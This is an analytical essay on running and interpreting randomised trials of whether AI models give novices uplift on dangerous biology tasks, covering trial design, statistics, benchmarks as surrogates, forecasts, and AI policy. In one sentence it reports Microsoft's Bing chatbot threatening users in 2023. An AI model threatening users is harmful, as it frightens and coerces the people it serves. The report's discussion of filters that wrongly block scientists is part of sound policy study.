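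Researchers have already used this design. The Oxford medical trial, for example, compared three language models with one control group. CGD recommends adding an arm in which participants get a cheaper model or one that works on ordinary phones, because a government could afford to provide it. In a misuse trial, the equivalent would be a model with published weights. An attacker can use such a model regardless of the safeguards the leading companies adopt, so comparing it with the newest commercial model would show how much difference those safeguards could make.

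### Standing teams and earlier results

Righetti wants a few dedicated teams that would keep their staff and procedures from one trial to the next, to shorten preparation. CGD mentions a medical version, clinical trial networks, in which a group of sites works together on successive studies. If a standing team with steady funding could prepare a repeat trial in three months, it would save at least nine months. Nobody has shown that three months is realistic, but the tasks, training material and safety procedures would already exist from the first trial.

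A study can be quick when much of this is already in place. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI, working with Google DeepMind and supported by the education ministry, ran an eight-week trial of an AI learning tool with more than 1,700 mathematics pupils. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. But schools already have pupils, classrooms and timetables, which an attempt to reproduce parts of a dangerous project lacks.

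CGD also proposes a registry where researchers would post midway and final results before writing a paper. In the wet-lab trial, the wait after the last session was three times as long as the sessions themselves, and a registry could have saved much of that time. This may be the easiest way to get results sooner, since it needs no new method or extra participants.

Some of that time is unavoidable, because scientists have to finish testing the samples and a misuse trial needs a security review before anyone publishes even a summary. Early figures are also more likely to contain mistakes. Medicine has tried compulsory posting on a slower schedule. US law requires the results of many drug trials to appear in a public registry, generally within a year of the main data collection.

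A second registry would record pilot studies that never led to a trial, with prizes for researchers who report them. CGD points to Uganda, where so many small mobile-health pilots had accumulated by 2012 that the government suspended new ones. A record of failed pilots would save a new team from spending months on a task that another team has already abandoned.

### Task libraries and model snapshots

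Shared task libraries would also reduce the preparation a trial needs. The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected "huge economies of scale" if a consortium of organisations contributed tasks, because no single organisation would have to pay for the whole set.

The wet-lab trial lost most of its statistical power because its planners overestimated how many novices would succeed. A library could also prevent this mistake by recording how often novices complete each task unaided. The next team could then choose a suitable sample size, or an easier task that needs far fewer people.

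Tasks become less useful over time, however. If the library is public, they can end up in the training data of new models, which then perform better on them than on similar work. A private library stays useful for longer but helps fewer teams. The recorded success rates would also need updating as search engines and other everyday tools improve. No shared library for uplift trials seems to exist yet, although anyone who repeats the wet-lab trial will reuse its tasks.

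Fixed snapshots would keep the model from changing during a trial. Paskov and colleagues say developers would have to guarantee that the version will stay the same for the length of the study, provide a label that identifies both the model and its surrounding settings, and offer access through a secure research environment if the model is too sensitive to hand over. Researchers would also want a way to verify the label. Snapshots would not make a trial shorter, but without them a team that discovers an unannounced update in week six may have to start again.

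Snapshots would be even more useful if developers kept them after the trial. Suppose somebody writes a better biology benchmark in 2028. To find out whether it would have predicted the wet-lab result, researchers need to run it on the models from 2025, which they can't do if the companies have withdrawn them. Storing an old model costs little, but giving outsiders access to it takes staff time and creates some security risk.

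Current practice is a long way from this. Both of the large biology trials from 2025 added new models while they were running.

### Thirty-three guidelines

Better advice could help new teams avoid repeating old mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They cover steps such as fixing the model version, measuring participants' skill with AI before assignment, and giving the control arm an interface that looks the same but has the AI switched off. Teams can use the guidelines as a checklist before a trial, and funders or reviewers can use them to assess one afterwards.

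They also rank studies by how far other people can check them. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. Above that, they share data and code, then have an independent party confirm that the shared material is complete. At the top, other researchers repeat the analysis or the study.

Some of this advice would make trials slower. For new claims about the effects of AI, Kelly and colleagues want a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. They argue that early studies set precedents and that the stricter threshold cuts false positives from 5% to 0.5% when there is no real effect. It also requires a larger sample. The wet-lab trial needed about 72 people per arm for its one-sided test. For a two-sided test at 0.005, the 8.57 in the sample-size formula becomes (2.807 + 1.282)<sup>2</sup>, or 16.7, and the trial would need about 141 people per arm.

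Kelly and colleagues also advise teams without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the 0.005 significance level requires between 166 and 296 people per arm. The median study in the RAND interviews had 110 people in total.

The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that a product improves people's work, where the main danger is hype. It suits a misuse trial less well, because missing real uplift could be the more serious error. With the wet-lab trial's sample, it would reduce the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from about 34% to about 6%. However, Kelly and colleagues allow weaker thresholds for direct replications or for trials with more than 1,000 people per group, and they want researchers to treat P values as a scale of evidence and report effect sizes. A repeat of the wet-lab trial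 with newer models might qualify as a replication, though a sceptic could argue that a new model makes it a new claim.

The paper proposing the framework acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that small teams may struggle to afford to follow them.

### Looking at the data early

A conventional trial produces results at the end. An interim analysis is a check of the results so far, made at a point fixed in advance, and the trial stops if they are already clear. Medical trials do this routinely, partly because it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment.

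Each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false alarm, meaning a chance result that looks like a real effect. If AI has no effect and researchers test at the 5% level five times, at equal intervals, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but the figure here is lower because each look includes all of the earlier data. Statisticians correct for this by using stricter thresholds. The table compares two standard methods for five looks.

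| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| P value needed at look 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| Look 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| Look 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Look 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Look 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but if the trial runs to the end, it needs about 20% more people than a trial with a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming method needs only about 3% more, because it allows a very early stop only if the result is overwhelming. In medicine, an independent committee usually reviews the interim results, so that the researchers don't learn which arm is ahead and change their behaviour.

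How much time interim analyses save depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. They would have saved little in the wet-lab trial, because all participants worked through the same eight weeks. At week four, participants would still have been partway through their tasks, and only nine had completed the core tasks by the end. Interim analyses are much better suited to trials in which people join one after another and finish quickly, such as the persuasion experiments, or to a continuous trial.

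A trial that stops early because AI appears to help will tend to exaggerate the benefit, since chance results in AI's favour make an early stop more likely. Stopping because AI appears not to help leaves more uncertainty than a full trial would, with a confidence interval about 40% wider if only half of the planned participants have taken part. The extra uncertainty matters in misuse research, where a null result reassures people only if it rules out large effects.

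Kelly and colleagues recommend another kind of stopping rule, based on data quality. The team tracks measures such as how many people leave each arm, and pauses or stops the trial if one crosses a preset limit. In METR's second trial of programmers, a limit on unfinished tasks in the control condition might have given early warning that developers were avoiding tasks they had to do without AI, though it would not have revealed tasks they never submitted.

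### Phased roll-outs

Comparing early and late users of a new model saves time, because researchers don't have to recruit anyone and results can come within weeks. Paskov and colleagues report one researcher's view that uplift studies make too little use of such comparisons.

Economists call this a natural experiment. They usually compare changes over time, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose users in both groups complete 10 tasks a week before the release. Afterwards, the early group completes 13 and the waiting group 11. The waiting group's extra task must have a cause other than the model, such as a busy season, so the model's estimated effect is (13 − 10) − (11 − 10), or two tasks a week.

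This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new model. Paskov and colleagues mention releases by type of user, which are more likely to violate this assumption than releases staggered by server capacity or geography. People who pay for early access may have joined because they were about to start a demanding project, and organisations that pass a security check differ from the general public. Users who know they will soon have a better tool may also postpone difficult work, making the waiting group look less productive than usual.

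A company could remove most of these doubts by assigning places in the queue at random, which would give it a randomised trial at almost no extra cost. Software companies already assign users at random to different versions of a product, known as A/B testing, and CGD would like researchers to do more of it. The main limit is the time between the first group getting the model and the second. If that gap is four weeks, the trial can't measure an effect that takes three months to develop.

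Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms adopting AI coding tools used a method similar to this one, but the firms chose their own adoption dates. For safety research, a developer's cooperation matters more than the statistics, because only the developer can set the order of access and see what users do.

### AI agents in place of participants

A researcher at an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, suggested letting AI agents attempt a study's tasks before people do. An agent can run through a task overnight and reveal ambiguous instructions or a loophole in the scoring, which could save weeks of piloting.

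The wet-lab trial had a loophole of this kind, because participants who ordered the wrong DNA materials along with the right ones still got credit. An agent told to get the highest score might have ordered everything in the inventory and exposed the weakness before the trial began. But text-only agents would not have discovered that novices struggle to measure small volumes of liquid.

A bolder idea is to get the result by simulating the participants instead of running the trial. Paskov and colleagues mention simulated people with varied backgrounds as a way to explore questions quickly, but they warn that these agents may not behave as people do and should complement human participants, not replace them. Simulating a novice with a language model is difficult because the model has to respond without using most of its knowledge and make the mistakes a beginner would make.

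Medical researchers have begun to examine simulators of this sort. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) sets out a test that uses 7,207 registered clinical trials. Language models predict results from the trial records, and the researchers then alter what the models can read:

- They withhold the names of the treatment and the control, leaving the rest of the record in place.
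- They swap the descriptions of the two arms.
- They replace the drug with an unrelated one, such as the hay fever medicine loratadine in trials for heart and metabolic disease.

If a simulator's predictions depend on the treatment, they should change when the description of the treatment changes. If the simulator is just as accurate when the drug's identity is withheld, its accuracy must come from other clues, such as the disease or the type of control. Designers of uplift trials could adapt this test by replacing the chatbot in the trial description with a pocket calculator, but they would have far fewer real results to compare the predictions with, because only a handful of uplift trials exist.

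A less risky approach is to keep the real participants and use predictions only to sharpen the comparison between them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a language model to predict each participant's outcome. If the predictions use only information collected before assignment, they cannot favour either arm. Analysts remove the predictable part of each outcome and compare what is left between the arms. Poor predictions do not bias the estimate, and the method is designed so that they don't make it less precise either.

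The gain depends on *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. To a good approximation, the number of people needed falls to

$$n_{\text{adjusted}} = (1-R^2)\,n$$

A trial that needed 440 people per arm would need 330 if predictions explained 25% of the variation, and 418 if they explained 5%. The smaller reduction is more realistic for a rare outcome such as completing all the core tasks in the wet lab, because even a good judge of novices would struggle to pick out the few who succeed. The paper applies the method to five case studies. In the two where participants' information was purely numerical, the language model's general knowledge was enough to produce informative predictions.

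### Benchmarks as surrogate measures

Righetti's plan depends on benchmarks to cover the months between trials, so benchmark scores serve as a surrogate measure for uplift. Medical trials often use surrogates. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting for survival data could take years.

A plausible surrogate can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial measured deaths, patients who took either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

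In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for avoiding this. Among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome should not depend on which treatment they received. For benchmarks, this would mean that two models with equal scores always give novices equal uplift. That seems unlikely to hold exactly, because one model might explain its answers clearly and prompt users for missing details, while the other gives correct answers that only an expert can follow.

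A looser standard requires the surrogate to predict the size of the effect across many trials. Each model tested in a trial gives one point on a graph, with its benchmark score on one axis and the uplift people got from it on the other. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can estimate a new model's uplift from its score alone.

Two trials a year, with one model each, would fill in this graph very slowly. The table gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the true correlation between score and uplift, assuming the trials so far show a high correlation of 0.9.

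| Years of trials | Points on the graph | 95% interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

After two years, the data would be compatible with no relationship. Each point is also uncertain. The wet-lab trial's risk ratio could have been anything from 0.24 to 2.62, a range wide enough to hide most differences between models.

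Prediction is harder still because the newest model usually has the highest score, so its point would lie beyond the end of the line. With six evenly spaced points, the 95% prediction interval for the next point extends about 3.8 standard deviations above and below the line, compared with 2.3 with 20 points. The standard deviation here measures how far points typically fall from the line.

Testing several models in each trial would help. At two trials a year, three models per trial would give six data points, although points from the same trial share a control arm and tasks, so they would provide less information than points from six separate trials. Including an old, weak model alongside the newest ones would also help, because the slope of the line is easier to estimate from widely spaced scores than from scores bunched at the top.

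In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. A question that every recent model answers correctly cannot distinguish between them. A set of hard tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent models have made most of their gains on those tasks.

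According to Ellison and colleagues, researchers theorise that these hard tasks are relevant to real-world risk. A score on them may therefore be a better surrogate than a score on the whole benchmark, but only trials can establish that. If researchers change the benchmark, they also have to start the graph again, unless they can run the new benchmark on the models from earlier trials.

The records of past trials offer another surrogate, one closer to what people do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written questions much worse than models from 2026 did. Novices ask such questions, but benchmark designers tend to avoid them. A developer could give a new model the questions that participants typed in 2025 and ask experts to score the answers. This would take days and need no new participants. It would properly test only the first reply in each exchange,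 because participants who received better advice would have asked different follow-up questions.

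## How a trial result should bear on a policy decision

A trial result rarely settles a policy question by itself. It should change how confident policymakers are in a claim, by an amount that depends on how well the trial could detect an effect. Whether that change should alter a decision depends on the harm at stake, the burden of precautions, and whether the decision is reversible.

### What a null result is worth

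Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles a novice's odds of completing the core laboratory tasks, and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. She then reads that the wet-lab trial found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would have missed a real one 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give a null result 95% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, combines these figures:

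$$P(\text{doubling}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.32}{0.795} \approx 0.40$$

Her belief should fall only from 50% to 40%, because a null result was likely either way. The trial was better at detecting a tripling of the odds, with a power of about 73%. If she had given a tripling a 50% chance, the null result should move her further:

$$P(\text{tripling}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.27}{0.5 \times 0.27 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.135}{0.61} \approx 0.22$$

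A significant result would have been much stronger evidence than the null result was. It would have raised her belief in a doubling from 50% to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.05), or 88%, although small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect.

The null result also does little to settle a disagreement. If one official starts out 90% sure of a doubling and another 10% sure, they end up 86% and 7% sure. A null result from a trial with 90% power would leave them 49% and 1% sure.

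Calling the result "null" discards some of what the trial found. Four of the nine people who completed the core tasks had AI. This split would occur 25.1% of the time if AI made no difference, and 10.5% of the time if AI doubled the odds. If the official uses the count instead of the label, their belief in a doubling falls to 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.251), or 30%. The table repeats both calculations for larger effects.

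| Possible effect of AI | Belief before | After "no significant difference" | After the actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Triples the odds | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| Raises success from 5% to 25% | 50% | 4% | 1.4% |

The trial is strong evidence that AI doesn't increase novices' success rate fivefold, but only weak evidence that it doesn't double it. The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices, though it is large enough to be informative.

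These calculations compare one possible effect with no effect, while a real official would also consider smaller effects. They also use only the nine successes. Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks and estimated a 78% chance that AI helps at least a little with the core tasks, which is compatible with a low chance that it helps a lot.

Officials also have to decide what to do when trials have conflicting results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI scored 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10% for those without it. Averaging this with the wet-lab result would make little sense, because the trials tested different claims. The written test could support a measure meant to stop people from getting dangerous information, even if AI gives novices little help in the laboratory.

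### Forecasts recorded in advance

Readers can always claim they expected a result. The Forecasting Research Institute made this harder by asking its 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the wet-lab result before they saw it.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
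| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest from them. The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. But the virologists mainly erred by overestimating how well novices would do in both arms. The ratio between their medians for the two arms was the lowest of the three in the table, and close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks together. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could be due to chance.

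The institute also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

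A fall of about a third seems reasonable for a trial of this size, but some of it reflects what people learned about novices rather than about AI. The control arm did only about half as well as the median forecaster expected, and people who learn that novices are less able than they thought should lower their estimate of the risk, whatever they think of chatbots.

The range of estimates narrowed too. The institute takes this as a sign that the information built consensus, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which would have narrowed the range even without a trial.

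Benchmark results have had the opposite effect on expert opinion. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts gave a median annual risk of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, experts who multiply their estimate by five because of test scores ought to also consider trial results that show what novices can do with the models.

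The most useful part of the study for policy is its set of forecasts based on hypothetical results. The institute asked forecasters how they would estimate outbreak risk after a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A government that would tighten its rules at a risk of 0.5% can therefore work out roughly what trial result should trigger the change before anyone has a stake in how to read the data.

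A fivefold increase in success raises the estimated risk by a factor of only 2.3. One likely reason is that the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and what novices can learn from AI has little effect on the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory.

In his post for METR, Righetti calls such predictions a very useful reference point. Later trials can also test them. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 25% succeeded in a repeat with current models, nobody could plausibly claim that experts had expected it.

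### How much proof a rule should need

People disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems, before they make new rules. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in a 2024 article that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy.

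Uplift trials produce the kind of evidence that advocates of evidence-based AI policy ask for, because they compare people using AI with a control arm using existing technology. Many of these advocates also want laws that generate evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, and protecting outside researchers from being sued for testing a model's safeguards. Some also want governments to agree in advance which findings would lead to which measures. People who disagree about whether AI will give novices large uplift can still agree on what to do if a trial finds it.

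Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these calls for more evidence and warn that a high bar for evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks. Some harms, like the claims that trials cannot test, are hard to study, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and each looked like evidence of safety. Companies also decide what outsiders learn. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, although other developers could have learned from one.

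They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They also object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not list. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Laura Hiscott makes a similar case in *Smokescreen* (2025), but she notes that the comparison with tobacco has limits, since some leading figures in AI talk openly about the risks of their products.

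The history shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but not that a particular demand is unreasonable. The 2024 article called for strong evidence only before adopting highly committal policy.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a model with certain abilities. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule helps produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including independent third-party risk assessments and whistleblower protections.

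None of the fifteen is a compulsory trial, and it's not obvious whether one would count as a process rule or a substantive rule. It would produce evidence, as a process rule does. But if a company had to finish an eight-week trial before each release, the delay could make the rule as burdensome as a substantive one. Casper and colleagues describe the burden of registering a model as practically negligible, which is fair, but the burden of such a trial would not be negligible. A duty to help fund regular trials, or to give independent researchers early access to models, fits their argument better.

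The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

How a trial result should bear on a policy decision depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a model gives uplift, a small trial favours the company because it will often miss a real effect. A small trial also has a wide confidence interval, which hurts the company if it must show that uplift is below some limit. In the wet-lab trial, the interval for the main outcome had an upper end of 2.62, so a company could have used it to rule out a threefold increase in the success rate, but not a twofold one. Placing the burden on the company therefore gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial.

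### Acting now or waiting six months

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait for a trial. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might give novices large uplift, and a trial could report in six months. The company can add safeguards now, or it can release the model without them and wait for the result. Write:

- *q* for the probability that the model gives large uplift;
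- *r* for the extra risk of an outbreak in each half-year if it does;
- *H* for the cost of an outbreak;
- *s* for the share of the extra risk that safeguards remove;
- *k* for the number of half-years for which the decision has consequences;
- *c* for the cost of running the safeguards for six months.

Acting now is better if

$$q \times r \times H \times s \times k > c$$

The value of *r* comes from the forecasters, who put the annual risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3% if a trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. The extra risk is therefore 0.4 percentage points a year, or 0.2 per half-year. The other figures are assumptions that safeguards would remove half of the extra risk and cost $50 million over six months, mostly in lost business.

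If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards as soon as it has the trial's results, so *k* is 1. If it publishes the model's weights and people keep using their copies for five years, *k* is 10. In that case, acting now means holding the weights back for six months. For simplicity, we assume that this costs the same as adding safeguards and removes the same share of the risk. The table gives the value of *q* above which the company should act now.

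| Cost of an outbreak | Model stays on the company's servers | Company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 5% |

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect on the threshold as making the outbreak ten times worse. Righetti therefore limits his plan for two trials a year to releases that a company can at least partly reverse.

An official who gave large uplift a 50% chance before the wet-lab trial should put it at about 1.4% after seeing the actual count. For a trillion-dollar outbreak, that would justify waiting if the model stays on the company's servers, where the threshold is 5%, but holding back if the company plans to publish the weights, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%.

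However, the 1.4% applies to models from mid-2025. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a newer model is so different that the old trial says nothing about it, in which case the official returns to 50%. Her belief is then

$$0.7 \times 1.4\% + 0.3 \times 50\% \approx 16\%$$

This is well above 5%, so she should no longer wait, even if the model stays on the company's servers. Moderate doubt about whether a good null result still applies can remove most of the reassurance it gave.

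The weakest input is *r*. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the overall risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Multiplying a guess like that by a trillion dollars can justify almost any precaution, so the exact thresholds deserve little trust. The comparisons between cells are more reliable because they don't depend on *r*.

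The calculation also assumes that the company follows the trial's result whichever option it chose, so a trial that fails to detect real uplift does the same damage either way. Waiting six months has value only if a trial is already in preparation.

### What laws and company frameworks ask for

The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on how companies can meet the Act's safety and security duties. Following the Code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), because companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, and can demand access to a model or recall it.

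Of these rules, the Code comes closest to requiring a trial. According to the summary in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign it commit to state-of-the-art evaluations "such as benchmarking, red teaming, and human uplift studies". Uplift studies are only an example, so a company could meet the commitment without running one.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code also sets a standard for tests, requiring testers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what potential attackers could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this appendix. A company can try to meet the requirement by giving the model more computing time or better tools. That helps to find the most the model can do, but it doesn't show how much of that help a novice would get.

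The law firm Kennedys notes that a provider must be able to show why its model's systemic risks are acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so a null result from a small trial should not be enough to meet it. Whether it is enough in practice will depend largely on whether the regulator asks for the trial's power and confidence interval or accepts a statement that the trial found no significant uplift.

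In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts after his veto, and they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law. Newsom had asked for more evidence, and the law should produce some because it is close to what Casper and colleagues mean by process rules.

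Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must publish a report before releasing such a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The company can choose its own tests. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the resulting regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires public reporting of safety evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues note.

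Company frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and commit the company to stronger precautions when test results reach them. These frameworks are mostly voluntary. Only a few jurisdictions have begun to put such requirements into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Amazon's thresholds, described earlier, depend partly on how much a model improves people's plans, so applying them in full requires something like a trial. The other large developers have run uplift studies, but their frameworks do not appear to require a randomised one.

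Several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof of uplift, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The wet-lab trial later found no clear benefit from models of that period. The companies' decision was still reasonable, because they did not yet have the trial result and, by the calculation above, a modest chance of large uplift was enough to justify safeguards.

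None of these laws or codes appears to require a randomised trial, and a general requirement would be premature while so few teams can run one. A narrower rule could require any company that cites a trial as evidence of low risk to publish the number of participants, the smallest effect the trial was likely to detect, and the confidence interval. This would add almost no burden. SB 53 reports already have to summarise results, so California would only need to specify what a summary must contain.

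### Building safeguards before a trial shows the need

Righetti argues that companies should develop safeguards before any trial shows they are needed. He distinguishes between when a company should start building a safeguard and when the safeguard has to work reliably. The filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company starts only after a trial has found large uplift, it must either delay its next model or sell it without protection while engineers build the safeguards.

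Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and takes six months to build, and delaying a model costs the company $100 million a month. A company that builds early wastes $20 million if a trial shows no need for the safeguard. One that builds late loses $600 million if a trial shows that it was needed. If *q* is now the chance that the company will need the safeguard, building early is cheaper when

$$(1-q) \times 20 < q \times 600$$

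which is true whenever *q* is above about 3%. The figures are invented, but the delay would have to be far cheaper, or the safeguard far more expensive, to overturn the conclusion.

A safeguard is a greater burden to run than to build, because filters also block legitimate scientists. If users asked a model a million biology questions a week, ten of them dangerous, a filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop about 10,000 harmless questions. Wrongly blocking only 0.1% would reduce that to about 1,000. Righetti expects early use to bring such improvements, since customers complain about bad refusals and testers find ways round the filter. He also expects refusals to matter more as models become more useful for science.

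A company could first run a new filter silently, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Engineers could then reduce the errors before the filter wrongly blocked any scientists. But a silent filter protects nobody, and attackers have no reason to try to get round it, so the company would learn little about how well it withstands attacks.

Safeguards may also prove hard to remove. Suppose a large trial finds that a model gives novices almost no uplift. The company could loosen its filters and win back some frustrated biologists, but people would blame it for loosening them if anything then went wrong. Managers may well keep the filters in place regardless of the result. The remedy is to state in advance which results would loosen the safeguards and which would tighten them. For example, a company could promise to relax its filters for university laboratories if the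 upper end of a trial's interval falls below a doubling. The wet-lab trial would not have met that condition, and the promise would have given the company a commercial reason to help pay for a trial that could.
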